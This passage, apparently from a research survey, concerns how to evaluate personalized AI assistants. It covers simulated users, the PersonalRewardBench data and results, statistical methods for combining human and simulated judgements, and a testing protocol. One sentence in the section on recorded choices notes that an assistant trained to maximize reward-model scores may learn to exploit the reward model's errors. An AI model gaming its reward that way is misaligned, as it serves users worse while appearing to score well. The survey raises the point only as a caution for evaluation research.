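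The finding that realistic messages left the ranking unchanged may not apply to personalized assistants either. In *AutoSim*, one part of the simulator wrote messages and another judged results. A personalized assistant learns what the user likes from the messages, so unrealistic messages can change which method ranks highest.

If simulated users state their preferences more readily than real users do, a test can rank the wrong assistant first, even if its judge knows every user's taste perfectly. Suppose each user makes five requests and wants short answers. One assistant adapts only after the user mentions this preference. Another uses its first reply to ask about it, so only its last four replies are suitable. If simulated users state the preference in their first message, the waiting assistant gives suitable replies 100% of the time and the asking assistant 80%. If real users have only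 a 20% chance of mentioning it in each message but answer when asked, the waiting assistant's share falls to 46%, while the asking assistant's stays at 80%.

A more realistic simulator could correct that error. UserLM and the evolved personas, for instance, reveal information more gradually than ordinary prompted models do. But they would also have to choose short answers when the real user prefers them, and keep doing so in later conversations. None of the gains reported for UserLM, HumanLM and the evolved personas come from comparing a simulated user's choices among an assistant's responses with the choices of the person it represents.

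## What simulated users can support in a benchmark, and how to add human data

Simulated users can be useful in a benchmark even if they don't make the same choices real people would. How realistic they have to be depends on what the paper claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Are simulated users enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The code works | Any users who produce input in the right format | Yes |
| The method recovers preferences planted in synthetic users | Known tastes that the method can't guess from stereotypes, and a pooled model for comparison | Yes |
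| It beats a generic model on average | People's judgements of both models' responses | No, though a large simulated gain is a good reason to run the human test |
| It beats a pooled model on average | First-person judgements from enough people to detect a small difference | No |
| It serves individuals | Several judgements from each person, and a measure of how consistently people judge | No |
| It serves minority users | The same, from enough people whose earlier choices the pooled model got wrong | No |

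Simulation can support the claim about planted preferences because the researcher knows the right answers, but it can't show whether people have such tastes.

It is easier to test correctly with simulated users whether a personalized model beats a generic model than whether it beats a pooled one, because the first difference is usually larger. In PRISM-X, for example, one simulation correctly ranked the individually tuned and pooled models above the generic one but reversed the order of those two.

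An average gain also doesn't show that a method serves individuals. If one user in ten gains 20 points of accuracy and the others each lose 1 point, the average rises by 1.1 points even though most users are worse off.

### Exploring before a human test

Simulated users can also help researchers decide what to test on people. Hullman and colleagues describe simulate-then-validate, in which researchers simulate many designs and take only the most promising to a human study. As a caution, they cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A positive simulated result may therefore be weak evidence that an effect is real.

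*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou et al., 2026) uses simulation in this exploratory way, in studies for twelve industry partners. In the study closest to personalization, simulated drivers asked a car assistant to cancel a stop on their route. The researchers made two versions of each of 50 personas, one that volunteered its travel preferences and one that revealed them only when asked. The assistant satisfied the preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often for drivers who volunteered them. This result held with all three simulator models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but on another task, involving a breakfast stop, it depended on the simulator model.

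This is good evidence that the assistant serves users badly if they don't state their preferences, and the developer can act on it. But the simulation can't show how many real drivers are like this, because the researchers chose how many simulated drivers would be.

In another study, simulated clients judged revisions to a business contract. Clients with personas accepted a revision of both the payment and liability terms 17 percentage points more often than a revision of the liability terms alone. Clients without personas accepted it 15.5 points less often. Zhu and colleagues caution that the prompts also differed in other ways, but the best design in a simulation may still depend on how the researcher describes the audience. Neither ranking came from real clients, and they present their results as hypotheses for human testing rather than validated predictions.

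### Recorded human choices

A benchmark doesn't need simulated judges if it asks models to predict choices that people have already made. The main benchmark of this kind for personalization is PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues introduced in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. It combines PRISM with Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and pick the better answer. Three filters removed much of the data.

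| Data remaining | Arena pairs | Arena users | PRISM pairs | PRISM users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33,000 | 13,383 | 68,371 | 1,396 |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 | 1,004 | 52,580 | 1,294 |
| Pairs on which reasonable people could disagree | 3,927 | 353 | 26,663 | 734 |
| Pairs on which five judge models were not unanimous | 1,338 | 131 | 16,705 | 720 |

Language models applied the last two filters. GPT-4o-mini decided which pairs reasonable people could disagree about, and its decisions matched the researchers' labels about 83% of the time. Then five models judged each remaining pair in both orders. The researchers dropped the pairs on which all five agreed, because they thought either the choice was too obvious or the user had answered carelessly or in bad faith.

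The unanimity filter is a problem for research on minority users because it removes the pairs that would show that someone consistently likes answers all five models reject. It also removes easy pairs, which a pooled model would predict well, so personalization can probably improve predictions more on the benchmark than in ordinary use.

For each test user, a reward model can learn from the earliest 70% of their choices and has to predict the rest. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the main methods and their own on the benchmark. All the results in the table use the same small Llama model.

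| Reward model | Uses the user's past choices | Accuracy, Chatbot Arena | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | No | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Prompted judge with SynthesizeMe | Yes | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| PAL | Yes | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Group Preference Optimization | Yes | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| Variational preference learning | Yes | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Pooled model | No | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled model with SynthesizeMe | Yes | 69.8% | 62.8% |
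| P-GenRM | Yes | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, combining 24 scores | Yes | 75.9% | 68.1% |

SynthesizeMe writes a persona from the user's past choices and adds the most informative of those choices to the prompt. The pooled model beat the three older personalized reward models by at least five points on each dataset, partly because it trained on the much larger unfiltered data. Comparing a personalized method only with a prompted judge would not show the pooled model's advantage.

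P-GenRM did beat the pooled model. It writes a description of the user and a set of criteria for the question at hand, then scores both responses against them. With a single score, it was 5.5 points more accurate on Chatbot Arena and 2 points more accurate on PRISM. Combining 16 scores based on the user's own history with 8 based on the histories of similar users raised these gains to 8.7 and 4.8 points. The Arena gains are less certain, because each accuracy there has a standard error of about two points.

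Some of the gain may come from reasoning about the responses and combining scores, which the pooled model doesn't do. When P-GenRM used only the histories of eight similar users, its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, so the user's own history also matters. But this drop overstates the benefit of having the right history instead of none, because other users' histories can mislead the model. A fairer baseline would be the same reasoning model, trained and tested without any histories.

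More data per person might increase the gains. On Chatbot Arena, a judge's accuracy with SynthesizeMe rose about 0.8 points for each additional past choice. Ryan and colleagues did not find the same trend on PRISM, where people had only five or six conversations, so additional choices often concerned the same subject. Neither dataset includes a planned retest, so we don't know how many of the remaining errors any model could avoid.

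Zhang and colleagues also checked whether P-GenRM served some types of user worse than others. They grouped the PRISM data into 50 clusters by the preferences the model had inferred. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across clusters, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The median cluster had only 105 samples, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, and the method may serve all the clusters equally well. But a cluster's average can hide poor accuracy for individual users, and users whose preferences the model misread may be in the wrong cluster.

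A separate benchmark with a similar name, *Personalized RewardBench*, also leaves models room to improve. The best model in its paper, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain.

### What recorded choices cannot test

Recorded choices are people's own judgements, but they cover only responses that already exist, and a personalized assistant writes new ones. If a reward model scores the new responses, the test again relies on a simulated judge, and an assistant trained to maximize those scores may learn to exploit the reward model's errors. A reward model that correctly predicts the choice in 68% of pairs from 2023 may also be less accurate on a newer assistant's responses, which differ from one another in subtler ways.

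Recordings also can't show how a conversation would have gone with a different assistant. If the new assistant asks whether the user wants a short answer, the recording contains no reply. The user's later messages respond to the original assistant, so they may make no sense after a different response. Testing an assistant that adapts during a conversation therefore requires live or simulated users.

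### Combining human and simulated judgements

Researchers who can afford only a small human study can use simulated judgements to make its result more precise. Suppose *n* people each compare a response from method A with one from method B. Let *D* be how strongly a person prefers A, and *G* how strongly their simulated counterpart does. The researchers also simulate *N* more people from the same population, without asking them anything. They then estimate A's average advantage as

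$$\hat\theta=\bar D_n-\lambda\,(\bar G_n-\bar G_N)$$

where the bars denote averages over the *n* recruits or the *N* others, and λ controls how much the simulation counts. Statisticians call *G* a control variate. Prediction-powered inference extends the same idea to many kinds of estimate.

For example, suppose 200 recruits prefer A by 4 points on average. Their simulated counterparts prefer it by 12, and 10,000 other simulated people prefer it by 10. This suggests that the recruits like A slightly more than the average person does. With λ at 0.3, the estimate falls from 4 to 3.4 points (4 − 0.3 × 2). The simulator's estimate of 10 points may be far too high, but the same exaggeration appears in both simulated averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

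In general, the two simulated averages have the same expected value, so for any fixed λ the combined estimate is unbiased, however bad the simulator is. A good simulator makes the estimate more precise. If *N* is so large that its average barely varies, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma_D^2-2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(D,G)+\lambda^2\sigma_G^2\right]$$

This is smallest when λ = Cov(*D*, *G*)/σ²_G. Substituting that value gives

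$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma_D^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where ρ is the correlation between *D* and *G*. In the best case, then, *n* people give the precision of *n*/(1 − ρ²) people. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.2 gives the precision of about 208, and a correlation of 0.8 that of about 556. At the rates in PRISM-X, where each participant cost about £10.40, the weak simulator saves less than £100 in fees and the strong one about £3,700.

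*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) measured the savings for comparisons between pairs of chat models. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* calculated the best-case savings for twelve behavioural experiments. The table converts their results into the equivalent of a 200-person study.

| Source of simulated answers | Approximate correlation | Reduction in variance | Precision of 200 people |
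|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twins, median experiment | 0.03 | 0.1% | 200 |
| Digital twins, best experiment | 0.26 | 6.7% | 214 |
| GPT-4 as judge, Chatbot Arena | 0.35 | 12.2% | 228 |
| Fine-tuned reward model, Chatbot Arena | 0.50 | 24.8% | 266 |

The fine-tuned model had trained on people's judgements of other chat models, so a developer with such data can reuse it for each new model. On a smaller dataset, MT Bench, the fine-tuned model saved only 12.6%. Both judges gave badly biased win rates alone but were useful in combination with people. The savings would probably be lower when comparing a personalized model with a pooled one. Two unrelated chat models often differ in ways that most people notice, which a judge can predict without any information about the person.

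Other applications have brought modest gains. Hullman and colleagues describe one in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions on moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions made the human data worth at most 11,275 human decisions. They suggest asking whether a human sample large enough to correct the simulation would be large enough on its own.

The correlation must be calculated on the difference between each person's ratings of the two methods, as Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. A high correlation for each method separately is not enough. Suppose a simulator predicts how generously each person rates everything, but not which method they prefer. Its ratings might correlate at 0.9 with people's ratings of each method, which would suggest that 200 people plus the simulator give as much precision as over 1,000 people alone. But subtracting one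 rating from the other removes the effect of generosity, so the correlation for the difference is zero and the simulator adds no precision.

The gain in precision also depends on the number of simulated people, *N*. When *N* is finite, the factor becomes 1 − ρ²*N*/(*n* + *N*), where *n* is the number of real people. At a correlation of 0.8, adding 1,000 simulated people to 200 real ones gives the precision of about 429 real people, compared with about 556 if the supply of simulated people were unlimited.

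Giving the simulation too much weight can make the estimate worse than using no simulation at all. Suppose the weight λ is 1, and people's and simulated preferences have a correlation of 0.2 and equal variance. The variance of the estimate then rises by 60%, so a sample of 200 people gives only the precision of 125 people without simulation. Researchers therefore estimate λ from the human sample. This introduces a slight bias, which Zhou, Song and Zanette found negligible in their tests, but a small sample may not estimate λ well.

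Personalized methods complicate this because they need a history for each user. If the method learns from real choices for the 200 recruits but from simulated choices for everyone else, the two simulated averages no longer have the same expected value, so the estimate is biased. One solution is to draw the additional users from people who have already supplied profiles and choices, such as the 970 PRISM participants who did not return for PRISM-X. This works only if the people who did not return resemble those who did, or if researchers can correct for the differences.

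Combining human and simulated data improves the estimate of an average but doesn't show which individuals a method works for. It also helps little with small groups. If 20 of the 200 recruits are minority users, and the correlation between simulated and human judgements is 0.2, the combined data are about as informative as judgements from 21 minority users. Researchers who make claims about minority users have to recruit more of them.

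### A protocol for testing a personalized method

1. **State the claim and the population before the test.** The checklist by Batzner and colleagues covers the task, the target population and the source of the personas. As Kang's conditions require, judges should not know which method wrote a response, and the method should not learn from individual test judgements.

2. **Include two baselines.** A pooled model, trained on the same data with the same settings, shows whether personalization adds anything. An item-mean baseline shows whether the simulator is more accurate than a rule with no information about the individual.

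3. **Swap personas between users.** Repeat the simulated test with each judge playing someone else, while the responses stay the same. Any advantage that remains does not come from matching the right person. Ryan and colleagues used a similar control when GPT-4o-mini compared the personas from their largest model with what PRISM users had said they wanted. It found a strong match for 56% of users, but also for 46% to 47% of randomly paired ones.

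4. **Randomize the order of responses.** Simulated judges should see each pair in both orders, since they can strongly favour one position.

5. **Use several simulator models from different developers, and report each result.** Disagreement between them is a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models often share the same errors.

6. **Collect first-person judgements.** People should judge responses personalized for them. If the true win rate against the pooled model is 55%, an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 780 independent judgements. For 51%, the estimate in PRISM-X, it takes about 19,600. A simulator with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce either number by at most a quarter. Some participants should repeat their judgements days later, to measure the self-consistency ceiling.

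7. **Report results for each user, including the worst served.** With few judgements per person, bad luck can look like bad service. If a method predicted every user's choices with 65% accuracy, the unluckiest of 200 users would typically see it get only two or three out of ten right. Researchers should therefore use one set of choices to identify the users whom the pooled model serves worst, and another set to measure whether personalization helps them. If they used the same choices for both, these users would seem to improve even under a method that did nothing for them.
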